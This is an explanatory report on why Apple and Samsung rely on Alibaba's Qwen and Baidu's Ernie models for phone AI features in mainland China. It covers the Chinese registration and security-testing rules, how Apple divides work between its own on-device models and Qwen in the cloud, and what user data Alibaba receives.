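# Why Apple and Samsung use Chinese AI models in their phones in China

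## What Apple and Samsung offer in China, and with whom

Apple and Samsung Electronics phones sold in mainland China have different AI features from the same phones elsewhere. Some features that run on American companies' models in other countries use models from Alibaba and Baidu in China. Jie (2026) describes both arrangements in *Apple, Samsung turn to Chinese AI rivals to stay competitive*, published in the Korea Herald on 9 November 2026. Jie argues that foreign phone makers face a dilemma, because they have to depend on local technology companies to compete in the world's largest smartphone market, but those companies could in time become their rivals in AI.

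Jie reports that Chinese law does not expressly require a foreign phone maker to work with a domestic AI provider. But Park Seung-chan, a professor of Chinese studies at Yongin University, told the newspaper that such a partnership is "less a matter of choice than something they have to do" to enter the market. Lee Sang-woo, who teaches AI and data law at Inha University, said more mildly that a local partner already has infrastructure adapted to Chinese regulation, which the foreign company can use. Lee is describing a convenience rather than a condition of entry, and a company as rich as Apple might in principle build such infrastructure itself. Park and Lee are outside observers, so their comments are not evidence of what Apple or Samsung discussed with the regulator.

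Alibaba and Baidu are so far mostly potential rivals to Apple and Samsung. Alibaba grew out of online retail and Baidu out of web search, and they probably threaten handset sales less than users' habit of turning to the phone's own assistant. Alibaba already has a small opening on the iPhone. According to *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), an account of Apple's announcement by the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿), people who sign in with an Alibaba account will also see their requests in Alibaba's own assistant app.

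### The products and the partners

Apple Intelligence, which Apple presented in 2024, is a set of AI features for its devices, including tools that rewrite text, summarize notifications and translate calls. Testing in China began on 4 November 2026, almost two years after the American launch, according to Euronews in *Apple begins AI trial in China, powered by Alibaba* (2026). The first Chinese release does not include Siri AI, a version of Apple's voice assistant announced in June 2026 that can use what is on the screen and carry out tasks across several apps.

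Samsung's counterpart is Galaxy AI, which arrived with the Galaxy S24 phones in January 2024. Galaxy phones run Android, Google's operating system, and outside China Google also supplies some of the AI, such as Circle to Search, which lets users look something up by drawing a ring around it on the screen. Phones in China use Android itself but not Google's additional mobile services or its app store, as Hwang noted that month in the Korean business outlet KED Global. Samsung therefore needed another company to provide the search for this feature in China. Deng reported in *Samsung to integrate Baidu’s AI model into new Galaxy S24 handsets* that Samsung had chosen Baidu. The Asia Business Daily's *Apple, Unable to Launch 'AI iPhone' in China... Seeking Local Partners* names a second partner for the S24, Meitu, a company best known for photo-editing apps.

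Baidu's family of models is called Ernie. Its chatbot had passed 100 million users by the end of December 2023, four months after its public release, according to a company figure that Hwang cites. Ernie was therefore new but already widely used when Samsung signed up. Baidu also has a narrow role on the iPhone, where it handles searches that start from a picture.

Qwen is the name of both Alibaba's family of AI models and the assistant that Alibaba builds on them. According to people familiar with the arrangement who spoke to 爱范儿, the iPhone will use several Qwen models, which will change as Alibaba improves them. Many Qwen models are also open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained model and run it within the terms of its license. This has helped Qwen spread well beyond China. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reports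 that Korean developers published 1,845 models between January and August on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They built 46.8% of these on Qwen and 35.9% on all American models combined, so developers choose Qwen even where American models are available. These figures count published models rather than users, so they measure Qwen's standing among developers, not its market share.

Some descriptions of the Apple deal overstate it. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026) quotes Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, as saying that no top global hardware maker had before used a Chinese model as the main AI layer of its system in China. But Samsung had put Ernie into the Galaxy S24 almost three years earlier. It is also doubtful that Qwen is the main AI layer on the iPhone, because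 Apple's own models do a good part of the work there.

### Models on the phone and models in the data center

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible fragment (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. It then picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. The program calculates the likelihoods through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that series are the model's parameters.

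Training sets the values of the parameters. The developer's computers process enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next fragment more likely. Further training on sample conversations and graded answers turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. A model that accepts photos converts them into the same kind of numbers it uses for words and processes both together. What the model has learned is spread across its parameters, not stored as a list of statements, so a developer cannot simply delete a forbidden one. This is a practical difficulty for any supplier, Chinese or foreign, in a country with strict content rules.

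The number of parameters largely decides where a model can run. To produce text at a usable speed, a device needs the parameters in its working memory, since it goes through all or many of them for each new fragment. The space they take is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight, because a byte has eight bits:

- 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each: 3 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5 gigabytes (GB)
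- 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each: 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB

These sizes are illustrative and are not those of the models on Chinese iPhones. The iPhone 15 Pro, the oldest phone that supports Apple Intelligence, has 8 GB of working memory, some of which the operating system and open apps use. The first model fits, but the second is far too large. Even if it were stored less precisely, at 4 bits per parameter, it would take 13.5 GB and lose some accuracy. 爱范儿 also gives memory as the reason Apple excluded older iPhones from the Chinese release.

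An on-device model is small enough to run on the phone's own chip. It can work without a connection, and the request need not leave the phone. A cloud model runs in a data center, which receives the phone's request and sends back the answer. Cloud models can be much larger because the operator can spread their parameters over many chips, and larger models generally store more knowledge and handle complicated requests better.

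The Chinese version of Apple Intelligence uses both Apple's own models and Qwen. When someone circles a passer-by in a photo to remove them, one of Apple's models does the job on the phone. DoNews' *一文看清楚：iPhone 国行 AI主要有哪些功能*, a report on a trial of the test version, gives an example of a request that goes to Qwen, in which the user points the camera at an English menu and asks which dishes would suit someone who does not eat seafood. The testers also noticed that their iPhone 16 Pro became distinctly warm at normal room temperature, especially when they used AI features continuously. This only hints at how much on-device AI heats the phone and drains its battery, because the testers did not separate Apple's features from Qwen's and test versions often run hotter than finished ones.

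Where a model runs affects a phone maker's dependence on its supplier nearly as much as who made the model. An on-device model keeps working on phones already sold even if the phone maker and the supplier stop working together. A cloud model works only as long as its operator keeps it running, and the operator can change it at any time. Apple uses Qwen in the cloud, which makes it more dependent on Alibaba than an on-device model would. The features that run on Apple's own models would still work if the two companies ended their partnership, at least technically.

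News reports often blur this division. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) attributes nearly all the features, including photo editing and live translation, to Qwen, with some help from Baidu. 爱范儿 and Jie both attribute photo editing and live translation to Apple's own models. Their version is more credible because 爱范儿 sets out the division in detail from Apple's announcement. But Alibaba may have contributed to Apple's own models too. In August 2026 PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* relayed a Reuters report that Apple had trained a model specially for China with support from Alibaba. It gave no details of that support.

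### Where things stand in December 2026

Samsung has sold phones with its Chinese version of Galaxy AI since the Galaxy S24. City News Service's *In China's cutthroat phone market, AI becomes a necessity, not a luxury* lists the Galaxy S25 range at 5,999 yuan (about $821) to 13,199 yuan. Jie cites Chinese media reports from July 2026 that Samsung's work with Baidu now extends to the Galaxy S26.

Apple's version is nearly finished, but Apple had not released it as of 5 December. It is part of iOS 27.3, an update to the iPhone's operating system. Apple sent the third test version to developers on 30 November, American time, and to public testers on 1 December, according to Levytam's *Apple Releases Third Public Betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3, and More* (2026). AppleInsider considered it close to final and expected the public release later in December (*iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available*, 2026).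 MacDailyNews still listed the release as scheduled on 2 December.

The first release covers only the iPhone. Apple is still waiting for regulatory approval for the iPad, the Mac and its other devices, and has given no date for them. Which version an iPhone gets depends mainly on where it was bought. Every supported iPhone bought in mainland China gets the Chinese version and, 爱范儿 reports, keeps it abroad. An iPhone bought elsewhere gets the Chinese version while it is in mainland China if its owner's Apple account has a billing address there, or if nobody has signed in to an account. Neither rule covers a visitor with a foreign phone and a foreign account. Xinhua reports that the Chinese version's connection to Qwen is optional and that users decide what to share with it.

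### What kind of dependence

Apple and Samsung both use some AI from other companies wherever they sell phones. On iPhones sold outside China, ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, fills the role that Qwen has in China, and on Galaxy phones sold outside China, Google fills much of the role that Baidu has there. In China, the two phone makers choose from a different and shorter list of suppliers.

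Apple and Samsung may use Chinese models partly because of Chinese law. A generative AI service for the public has to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator. By March 2024, according to the Asia Business Daily, the CAC had approved 117 such products, none of them developed abroad. In July 2026, however, Apple Intelligence and Galaxy AI were both among seven smartphone services on its register, so being a foreign brand evidently doesn't prevent registration by itself. Availability may be another reason, since a phone maker cannot build on Google's services where Google does not offer them, whatever the law requires of phone makers. The companies may also rely on Chinese partners partly by choice, because a partner with a tested model, a Chinese audience and experience with the regulator saves time even where a company could manage alone.

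How long Apple and Samsung would depend on Chinese AI models differs under these explanations. If the law requires the dependence, it would last until Beijing changed its rules. If it exists because companies such as OpenAI and Google don't serve China, it would shrink if they began to. If it is a matter of convenience, Apple or Samsung could end it themselves, though with some drawbacks. Jie's report leaves open which explanation applies to which parts of the two arrangements.

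## What Chinese rules require of an AI service on a phone

Chinese law sets conditions for any generative AI service open to the public, whoever provides it. Alibaba and Baidu have had models that meet these conditions since 2023. So the difficulty of meeting them as a newcomer matters more to Apple and Samsung than the lack of an explicit rule about partners.

### Whom the Interim Measures cover

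The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies published in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone, Chinese or foreign, who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, explains that the final version expressly excludes research and internal company use, which the April 2023 draft did not. The official questions and answers on the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, confirm this exclusion. Apple could therefore test an unregistered model on its own staff in Shanghai, but could not release it to iPhone owners.

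Providers are legally responsible for what their models produce, much as if they had written it themselves. The Measures forbid violent and pornographic content, as well as content that incites people to subvert the state, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads harmful falsehoods. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, remove it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report it to the authorities. Providers must get training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information in the data. They may not collect more personal information from users than they need, or unlawfully keep requests that reveal who made them.

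A company counts as a provider even if it only offers its model through a programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. When an iPhone passes a question to Alibaba's Qwen, Apple and Alibaba plausibly both count as providers, so Apple cannot assume that it complies just because Alibaba does.

### Assessment and registration

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The phrase is vague, but it probably covers a general assistant that answers questions for millions of people. The algorithm filing comes from older rules, which *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces back to 2022. Rules of January 2023 on synthetic media require both the company that supplies the technology and the company that runs the service to file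 their algorithms. The same overview lists new measures from 2026 on AI that imitates human interaction, which could affect voice assistants if regulators treat them as companions rather than tools.

The security assessment has grown into a separate registration procedure, which news reports often call approval. A provider applies to the CAC's office in its province or city. It submits its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The local office examines these and passes the application on to the national regulator. Formally, the provider is filing documents rather than applying for a license, but the CAC can keep a service off the register, so "approval" is close to accurate.

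The register held 117 products in March 2024. It had grown to 439 by the end of June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), and China Daily reported more than 700 by the end of that year.

An app that connects to another company's registered model does not need full registration, only a record with the local CAC office. MLex counted 233 such apps and functions in June 2025. In practice, the registered model has had to be a Chinese one. Samsung sold Galaxy AI in China for two and a half years before the service appeared on the national register, and probably relied on Baidu's registration for the cloud features in the meantime.

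### The tests in the security standard

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes what the safety assessment should contain. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but its introduction says it supports registration, so a provider that ignored it would be unlikely to succeed in registering. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from a research center at Georgetown University, cautions that the stricter measures may be difficult to enforce because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

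The standard lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values" and include incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations and seven concern the rights of individuals. The remaining two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical information. The provider writes questions likely to bring out these risks, tests the model on a sample of the questions and counts the results.

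| What the provider prepares or tests | Required size or result |
|---|---|
| Questions that test the model's answers | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks |
| Answers free of every listed risk | At least 90%, in a sample of 1,000 questions or more |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; it refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500; it refuses at most 5% of a sample of 300 or more |
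| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates |
| Training data free of illegal or "unhealthy" content | At least 96% in a manual check, 98% in an automated one |

With the smallest permitted samples, a model passes if at least 900 of its 1,000 answers are clean and it refuses at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 legitimate ones. A provider needs some margin. If the questions are a random sample, a model that gives clean answers exactly 90% of the time would fail about half of such tests, while one at 92% would pass about 99 times in 100.

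The limit on refusals means a model cannot pass by declining every question that touches on politics. It must answer questions about China's political system, history, beliefs and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health. A supplier needs to know which answers the regulator will accept, so a company that has already been through the process has an advantage.

The standard applies the 90% threshold to the model's original output, before any other software has processed it. This definition may matter more than the percentages to a phone maker that wants to use a foreign model, because a content filter added after the model may stop a bad answer from reaching the user but does not raise the model's score. To raise the score, the phone maker would have to retrain the model or persuade its owner to do so.

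The model's owner would also have to let assessors inspect records of its training data. The standard allows foreign training data if the developer combines it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, but doesn't define "reasonable". Developers have to exclude any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or unhealthy. Assessors then sample records of the data's origin, contracts for purchased data and consents for personal information. AI companies usually guard such records closely, and an American supplier might well refuse to show them to a Chinese assessor.

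Alibaba's cloud company and Baidu helped draft the standard, as did Huawei's cloud company and the phone maker OPPO. Apple and Samsung are not among the drafting organizations, but they have partners who know the tests unusually well. The Chinese companies' role in the drafting doesn't prove that the tests favor Chinese models.

A provider has to repeat its own assessment after an important update to the model. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), a report on the news site ChinaTechNews.com, states that Apple must also let the government approve continuing updates to its AI models. The standard does not contain this condition, so if the report is right, the condition must come from the registration procedure or from Apple's own dealings with the regulator.

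### Labels on generated content

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label what their models generate. China's market regulator and standards agency jointly set out the technical details in a mandatory standard, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025). It distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which software can read.

An explicit label on a text is a notice at the beginning, end or a suitable point in between. On a picture, it sits at an edge or corner, in letters at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side. An implicit label is an entry in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the file) that marks the content as AI-generated and identifies the service that produced it. Under the accompanying CAC measures, a user can ask for a copy without the explicit label. The provider may supply one if its user agreement makes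 the user responsible for labeling, and it must keep a record for at least six months.

These rules are easier to apply to a picture generated from scratch than to a photo from which the phone has erased a passer-by, so a phone maker has to decide which edited photos count as AI-generated. The rules also affect Apple as an app store operator, because operators must ask whether an app generates content with AI and check its labeling.

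### User data and the cloud

The rules on personal data push companies to do their cloud processing in China but don't quite require it. According to 解 and colleagues, the AI rules rest on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The last of these requires companies that handle more personal information than a threshold set by the CAC to store in China what they collect there, and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad.

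Under CAC rules of March 2024, a company needs that assessment if it sends abroad the personal information of more than 1 million people in a year, or the sensitive information of 10,000, with some exceptions. Requests to a phone assistant can easily contain names, addresses or details of an illness. If Apple sent all its Chinese users' requests to servers in the United States, it would probably pass both thresholds soon after launch. Using a data center in China avoids the problem. Apple has kept Chinese customers' iCloud data in the country since 2018, where a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government operates the service. Running the model on the phone is an even simpler solution for requests that stay on the device.

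The security standard also allows a provider to train its models on what users type, but the provider must tell users and give them a convenient way to opt out, such as a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. According to Xinhua, Alibaba has gone further and promised not to train its models on iPhone users' requests or the answers. Outsiders have no easy way to check whether it keeps this promise.

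### The seven services of July 2026

On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that it had registered Apple Intelligence and six other on-device generative AI services for phones. 新华网's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reproduces the notice, which cites the Interim Measures as its legal basis. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) lists the other six providers as Samsung, Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi and ZTE. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) lists Nubia, a ZTE brand, in place of ZTE.

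According to Caixin, the list was the first in which the CAC cleared models made specifically for smartphones. 魏 and 鲁 (2026) reported in *3款手机端侧生成式AI服务完成备案，荣耀、小米、阶跃在列* that the regulator added services from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun on 23 September. StepFun is a model developer rather than an established phone maker, so the category is evidently not reserved for phone brands.

The July notice does not define "on-device". The security standard uses the term in its usual sense and sets extra duties for on-device models. Software on the phone has to check the generated content, using a keyword library or similar technology, and update the library regularly when the phone is online. It also has to keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. Users have to activate the service through an official channel, and they must be reminded repeatedly if they go a long time without a major model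 update. A request that never leaves the phone can therefore still be checked there, and it may be logged. Running a model on the phone avoids most of the rules on sending data abroad, but not the rules on content.

Apple's entry on the register is narrow. *苹果iPhone Duo国行版完成换证，新增Apple智能、通义万象、通义千问大模型备案编号* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed the registration on 8 July for use on the iPhone. This is consistent with Apple still waiting for approval for the iPad and the Mac. The notice covers on-device services, so it does not show that Apple could run its own large model in a Chinese data center.

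A cloud model that a phone uses must also be registered, but the phone maker doesn't need a second registration if the supplier already has one. Qwen's registration number contains a date in September 2023, and the number for Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's image and video model, contains one in October 2024. Apple needed its own registration, presumably because Apple Intelligence includes Apple's models as well as a connection to Alibaba's. Apple's number contains the date 16 June 2025, more than a year before the registration was complete, so these dates may record when an application entered the system rather than when it succeeded.

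According to 手机之家's *网信部门公示7款手机端侧生成式人工智能备案，三星盖乐世AI上榜* (2026), every device with generative AI features has to show the registration details in its interface, so owners should be able to see them.

### Network access permits

The CAC registers the AI service, but the phone itself also needs a network access permit from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) before a company can sell it for use on Chinese networks. In October 2026, users browsing the ministry's records found that Apple had renewed the permits for several iPhones on 29 September. The renewed entries included the AI registration numbers of Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang.

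*아이폰 접속 허가에 알리바바 큐원 올랐다…애플 인텔리전스, 중국 본토엔 아직 미출시* (송, 2026) lists the iPhone 15 Pro, 16 Pro, Air, 17 and 18 Pro and the folding iPhone Duo among the phones concerned. It draws partly on the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The ordinary iPhone 15 and 15 Plus, which cannot run Apple Intelligence, kept their old permits. 金融界 gives the same three numbers and the same date as the Korean report. Its text is AI-generated from third-party data and would be weak evidence alone.

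The new permits tied Alibaba's two models to particular handsets. *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) presented the permits as clearance for the models, which is right for the iPhone but could mislead, because Alibaba had offered both to the Chinese public long before. It is unclear whether the ministry examined the models again or copied their numbers from the CAC's register. The Interim Measures do not mention these permits, but they require providers to obtain any license needed under other laws.

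Apple had still not released Apple Intelligence in mainland China when the permits came to light. As 송 points out, a name in the records does not mean that a feature works on the phone. The permits also cover an image model, although *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* expected the first version to come without Image Playground, Apple's app for generating pictures.

### Whether the law requires a Chinese partner

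News reports often state as fact that Apple must use Chinese AI models in China. *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, from the technology site BGR, says the Chinese government requires Apple to use local models. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* says Apple "had to partner" with Alibaba and Baidu because China restricts foreign AI technology. These are different requirements, since Apple could in principle use a local model without a local partner by training and registering its own in China.

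Neither duty appears in the Interim Measures. Their article on services from abroad lets the CAC have such a service blocked if it breaks Chinese rules, a condition that would make little sense if every foreign service were already illegal. The July list also suggests that neither duty exists, because Apple's own subsidiary, not Alibaba, registered Apple Intelligence. That evidence is limited, however, because neither Apple nor Samsung has shown that a foreign phone maker can register without Chinese help. Apple reportedly trained its model for China with Alibaba's support, and Samsung had worked with Baidu for more than two years by July.

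A clause in TC260's technical document of February 2024 came closest to a legal duty to use a Chinese model. It required a provider that built its service on another company's foundation model (a large general model that others adapt) to choose one registered with the authorities. No foreign model was on the register yet, so a phone maker without a suitable model of its own could turn only to Chinese suppliers. The chapter on models in the 2025 standard no longer contains this clause. But the easier route of local recording still depends on a registered model, so the effect on a company that uses another company's model is much the same.

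Rules that aren't specific to AI also push foreign companies toward a Chinese partner. China restricts foreign ownership of data centers and various online services, and the Interim Measures state that these restrictions apply to generative AI too. In 2024 the industry ministry began relaxing them in a few pilot areas. A foreign company that wants to run a model in the cloud for Chinese users may still need a Chinese company to operate the servers, as Apple does for iCloud, even if the model is its own, but this isn't an issue for a model that runs on the phone.

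In 2024 a CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies without a local partner faced a "difficult and long process". Because this comes from inside the regulator, it is better evidence of how officials apply the rules than outside scholars' comments are. The official also assumed that a company could go through the process alone. But this was one official's remark to a newspaper, made before any foreign phone maker had appeared on the register, and officials may have become more or less accommodating since.

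Park Seung-chan's claim to Jie that foreign companies have no real choice is therefore too strong as a description of the law, though it may fairly describe the business situation. Lee Sang-woo's more modest point about ready-made infrastructure fits the rules better. Alibaba and Baidu have registered models, question banks, keyword libraries and servers in China, all of which a newcomer would have to build or buy. Apple did at least part of this for the models that run on the phone. A large cloud model would take more work, and it might still need a Chinese operator because of the restrictions on foreign ownership.

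## How Apple divides the work between its own models, Qwen and Baidu

Apple's registration in China covers models that run on the iPhone, so Apple uses its own models for tasks small enough to run on the phone. Qwen answers harder questions if the user agrees, and Baidu handles picture searches.

### Which model does what

Apple calls its own models Apple Foundation Models (AFM) and, according to 爱范儿, has customized some of them for users in mainland China. Live translation and the removal of objects from photos run entirely on the phone, and Apple says it neither stores nor can read the personal data involved.

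Alibaba issued its own statement about Qwen's role on 31 October 2026. According to a report on the statement by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *阿里巴巴：千问将进入iPhone的Siri和写作工具，用户数据不用于训练* (2026), iPhone users can reach Qwen through Siri, the Writing Tools menu and Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera shows. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) gives the English names of two of these functions, "Compose with Qwen" and "Ask Qwen".

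It is less clear who supplies several smaller features, such as notification summaries. The best evidence is indirect, because Alibaba has good reason to advertise its part in the iPhone but doesn't claim to supply them. Hüber was too pessimistic in *Qwen-Chatbot*, a 3 November article on the German site ComputerBase, in writing that there was no reliable information on which features use Qwen, since Alibaba had named its three functions by then.

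| Feature in the first Chinese release | Whose model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Live translation | Apple, on the phone | Confirmed by Apple |
| Removing objects from photos | Apple, on the phone | Confirmed by Apple |
| Rewriting, proofreading and summarizing text | Probably Apple | Inferred |
| Summaries of notifications, emails and recorded calls | Probably Apple | Inferred |
| Photo search in everyday language | Probably Apple | Inferred |
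| Genmoji (emoji made from a description) | Probably Apple | Inferred |
| Fuller answers through Siri, including on photos and documents | Qwen, in the cloud | Confirmed by Apple and Alibaba |
| "Compose with Qwen" in Writing Tools | Qwen, in the cloud | Confirmed by Apple and Alibaba |
| "Ask Qwen" in Visual Intelligence | Qwen, in the cloud | Confirmed by Apple and Alibaba |
| Search from a picture in Visual Intelligence | Baidu | Reported by 爱范儿 |
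| Wider AI search and improvements to Siri | Baidu | Reported in July, absent from later accounts |

Apple's own models handle some demanding work, including live translation, so translated conversations in China aren't sent to Alibaba. 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), a report on the first test version, explains that live translation works in messages, phone calls and FaceTime video calls. With recent AirPods, Apple's earphones, it also works in face-to-face conversation.

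The Writing Tools menu includes both Apple's tools, which edit existing text, and Qwen, which writes new text from a description. A user who leaves Qwen switched off can polish an email but can't have the phone draft one on a given subject. This fits the October forecast in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* that text generation would be limited. "Compose with Qwen" also makes pictures, probably with Alibaba's image model Tongyi Wanxiang, since that model's registration number is in the iPhones' network access permits. Apple and Alibaba mention only Qwen.

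Baidu's role looks smaller now than it did in the summer. In July, TechNode's *Baidu to power AI search for Apple's Apple Intelligence in China* (2026) cited unnamed sources who expected Baidu to supply an AI search function that understood both pictures and text, and to improve Siri. By the end of October, 爱范儿 reported that Baidu handled only picture search, while Qwen handled understanding and writing text. The later account is better evidence for the first release because it followed Apple's announcement. The July sources may still have described real plans that Apple dropped or postponed.

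### A question about a PDF, step by step

Suppose an iPhone owner in Shanghai has a PDF of her rental contract and wants to know how much notice she must give before moving out.

1. She has already switched on the Qwen extension and signed in to it.
2. She selects the PDF and puts her question to Siri. Siri's software works out whether Qwen is better suited to answer it.
3. If so, the iPhone asks for her permission to send the question and the file.
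4. Once she agrees, both go to Alibaba's data center, where one of the Qwen models reads the contract and writes an answer. Alibaba also has to keep the answer within Chinese content rules.
5. The answer comes back to the iPhone, and she reads it in Siri.

If she refuses in the third step, the contract stays on her phone. She can still select a passage and have Writing Tools summarize it, although a model small enough to run on a phone will probably summarize a long legal text less well.

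Apple runs every step except the fourth. Baptista, who reported for Reuters in August on a similar arrangement for the Mac, pointed out that this lets Apple offer features that comply with Chinese rules while keeping control of the interface. The user talks to Siri throughout, and Siri's software determines how many questions are sent to Alibaba.

### What Alibaba receives

Alibaba receives the question and any photo or document the user has agreed to send with it. Encryption protects them on the way to the data center, but Alibaba, which runs Qwen, needs them in readable form for the model to answer.

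How easily Alibaba can link a request to a person depends on how they signed in. If they use an existing Qwen account, Alibaba adds the request to what it already knows about that account. These requests also appear in the Qwen app, so Alibaba must keep at least a history of them. 爱范儿 explains that someone without a Qwen account can sign in through Apple and hide their email address. Apple's sign-in system normally gives a company a fixed identifier in place of the address, so Alibaba could probably still tell that two requests came from the same user, but not who the user was. Hiding the address also does little to protect the identity of the woman with the rental contract, because the contract presumably contains her name.

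Apple seems to have added the option to sign in through Apple late. On 8 August, it published a Chinese guide to using Qwen on the Mac. MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026) reports that the guide told users to sign in to their own Qwen account, and that Apple withdrew it in less than a day. The guide covered only Siri and Writing Tools, according to 爱范儿's *国行苹果 AI 现身官网* (2026), so Visual Intelligence is also new. Apple has not explained the withdrawal. The simplest explanation is that it published the guide too early, since Apple Intelligence still isn't running on Chinese Macs.

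Alibaba's October promise mentions only training, while the August guide, as Baptista describes it, also barred Alibaba from using the material to improve its models. "Improve" could cover uses such as having staff read real requests to find out where Qwen fails. Apple and Alibaba may well have agreed on the same terms all along and summarized them differently. A promise about training also leaves open how long Alibaba keeps a contract after answering a user's question about it, and under what conditions the authorities could ask to see it.

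In the summer, people examining a test version of iOS 27 found text meant for Chinese users, which TechNode summarized. According to this text, the phone itself processes the requests that Apple's own models handle, and sends them neither to Apple nor to the local company that supplies a required security mechanism. Apple would collect some information anonymously and share it only in aggregate. Text in test software can change before release, but this text agrees with what Apple announced in October. A Chinese company, which the text does not name, therefore has a part even in the features that run on Apple's models.

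### Which iPhones get the Chinese version

An iPhone bought in mainland China has Qwen rather than ChatGPT, even if the phone is now elsewhere and the Apple account is set to another country or region. For example, someone who buys an iPhone in Beijing, moves to Toronto and opens a Canadian account will still have Qwen.

An iPhone bought in Hong Kong, which does not count as mainland China here, gets the Chinese version if its owner uses it in the mainland with a mainland account. It probably switches back to the international version when the owner returns to Hong Kong, because the rule for phones bought outside the mainland requires the phone to be in the mainland. Apple's support page describes a similar condition for the block on Apple Intelligence before the Chinese launch, which for phones bought abroad depended on being in the mainland with a mainland account. But 爱范儿 also writes that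 people who have the Chinese version keep it when they travel, and doesn't limit this to phones bought in the mainland.

A French tourist in Shanghai with a French iPhone and a French account meets none of the conditions for the Chinese version. Apple says Apple Intelligence continues to work when people travel, so the tourist should keep the international version, except for ChatGPT. Apple offers ChatGPT only where OpenAI does, and OpenAI doesn't offer it in mainland China. The tourist wouldn't have Qwen either, but would have Apple's newer features, which Shanghai residents can't get on their own phones. Apple apparently doesn't regard such visitors as part of the public that the Chinese rules on generative AI are meant to cover.

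In the first release, the owner must also set both the phone and Siri to English or simplified Chinese, according to China Daily. Elsewhere, Apple Intelligence works in 16 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. The release will still reach many people at once because it also works on phones they already own. Counterpoint Research, a market research company, estimates in *With China in Apple’s AI Cart, Competition Set to Heat Up* (2026) that nearly 95 million iPhones in use in China can run Apple Intelligence.

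### How Apple's arrangement works elsewhere

Apple has five foundation models, two of which run on the device. These two have 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, according to Counterpoint Research. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger one takes 20 × 4 ÷ 8 = 10 GB, more than the working memory of an iPhone 15 Pro. It uses sparse activation, which means that only some of its parameters help produce each fragment of text. This reduces computation and may also let a phone leave the idle parameters in storage until it needs them.

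The larger model probably runs only on newer phones. Apple asks for up to 14 GB of storage for Apple Intelligence on the iPhone Air, the iPhone Duo and the iPhone 17 Pro and its successors, but up to 8 GB on other iPhones. These figures are for the international version, and it is not publicly known whether the customized Chinese models come in the same two sizes.

Outside China, Apple handles harder requests with a cloud model called AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which it built using licensed technology from Gemini, Google's family of models. Counterpoint Research wrote in July that the model runs on Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't see what users send. The Apple news site 9to5Mac adds that some cloud requests run on servers that Google provides exclusively for Apple, under matching privacy requirements. Neither Apple nor Google is supposed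 to have access to what users ask. Users can also choose to turn on ChatGPT.

An iPhone outside China can therefore try Apple's cloud before turning to another company's chatbot, but the Chinese version can't. If the woman with the rental contract lived in Singapore, Apple's cloud might be able to answer her question without any company reading the file. In Shanghai, if the model on her phone can't handle the contract, her other option is to send it to Alibaba. Counterpoint Research doubted that Apple could offer its cloud model in China because the data would probably have to stay with a local cloud company, though it said the exact hosting requirements were unclear.

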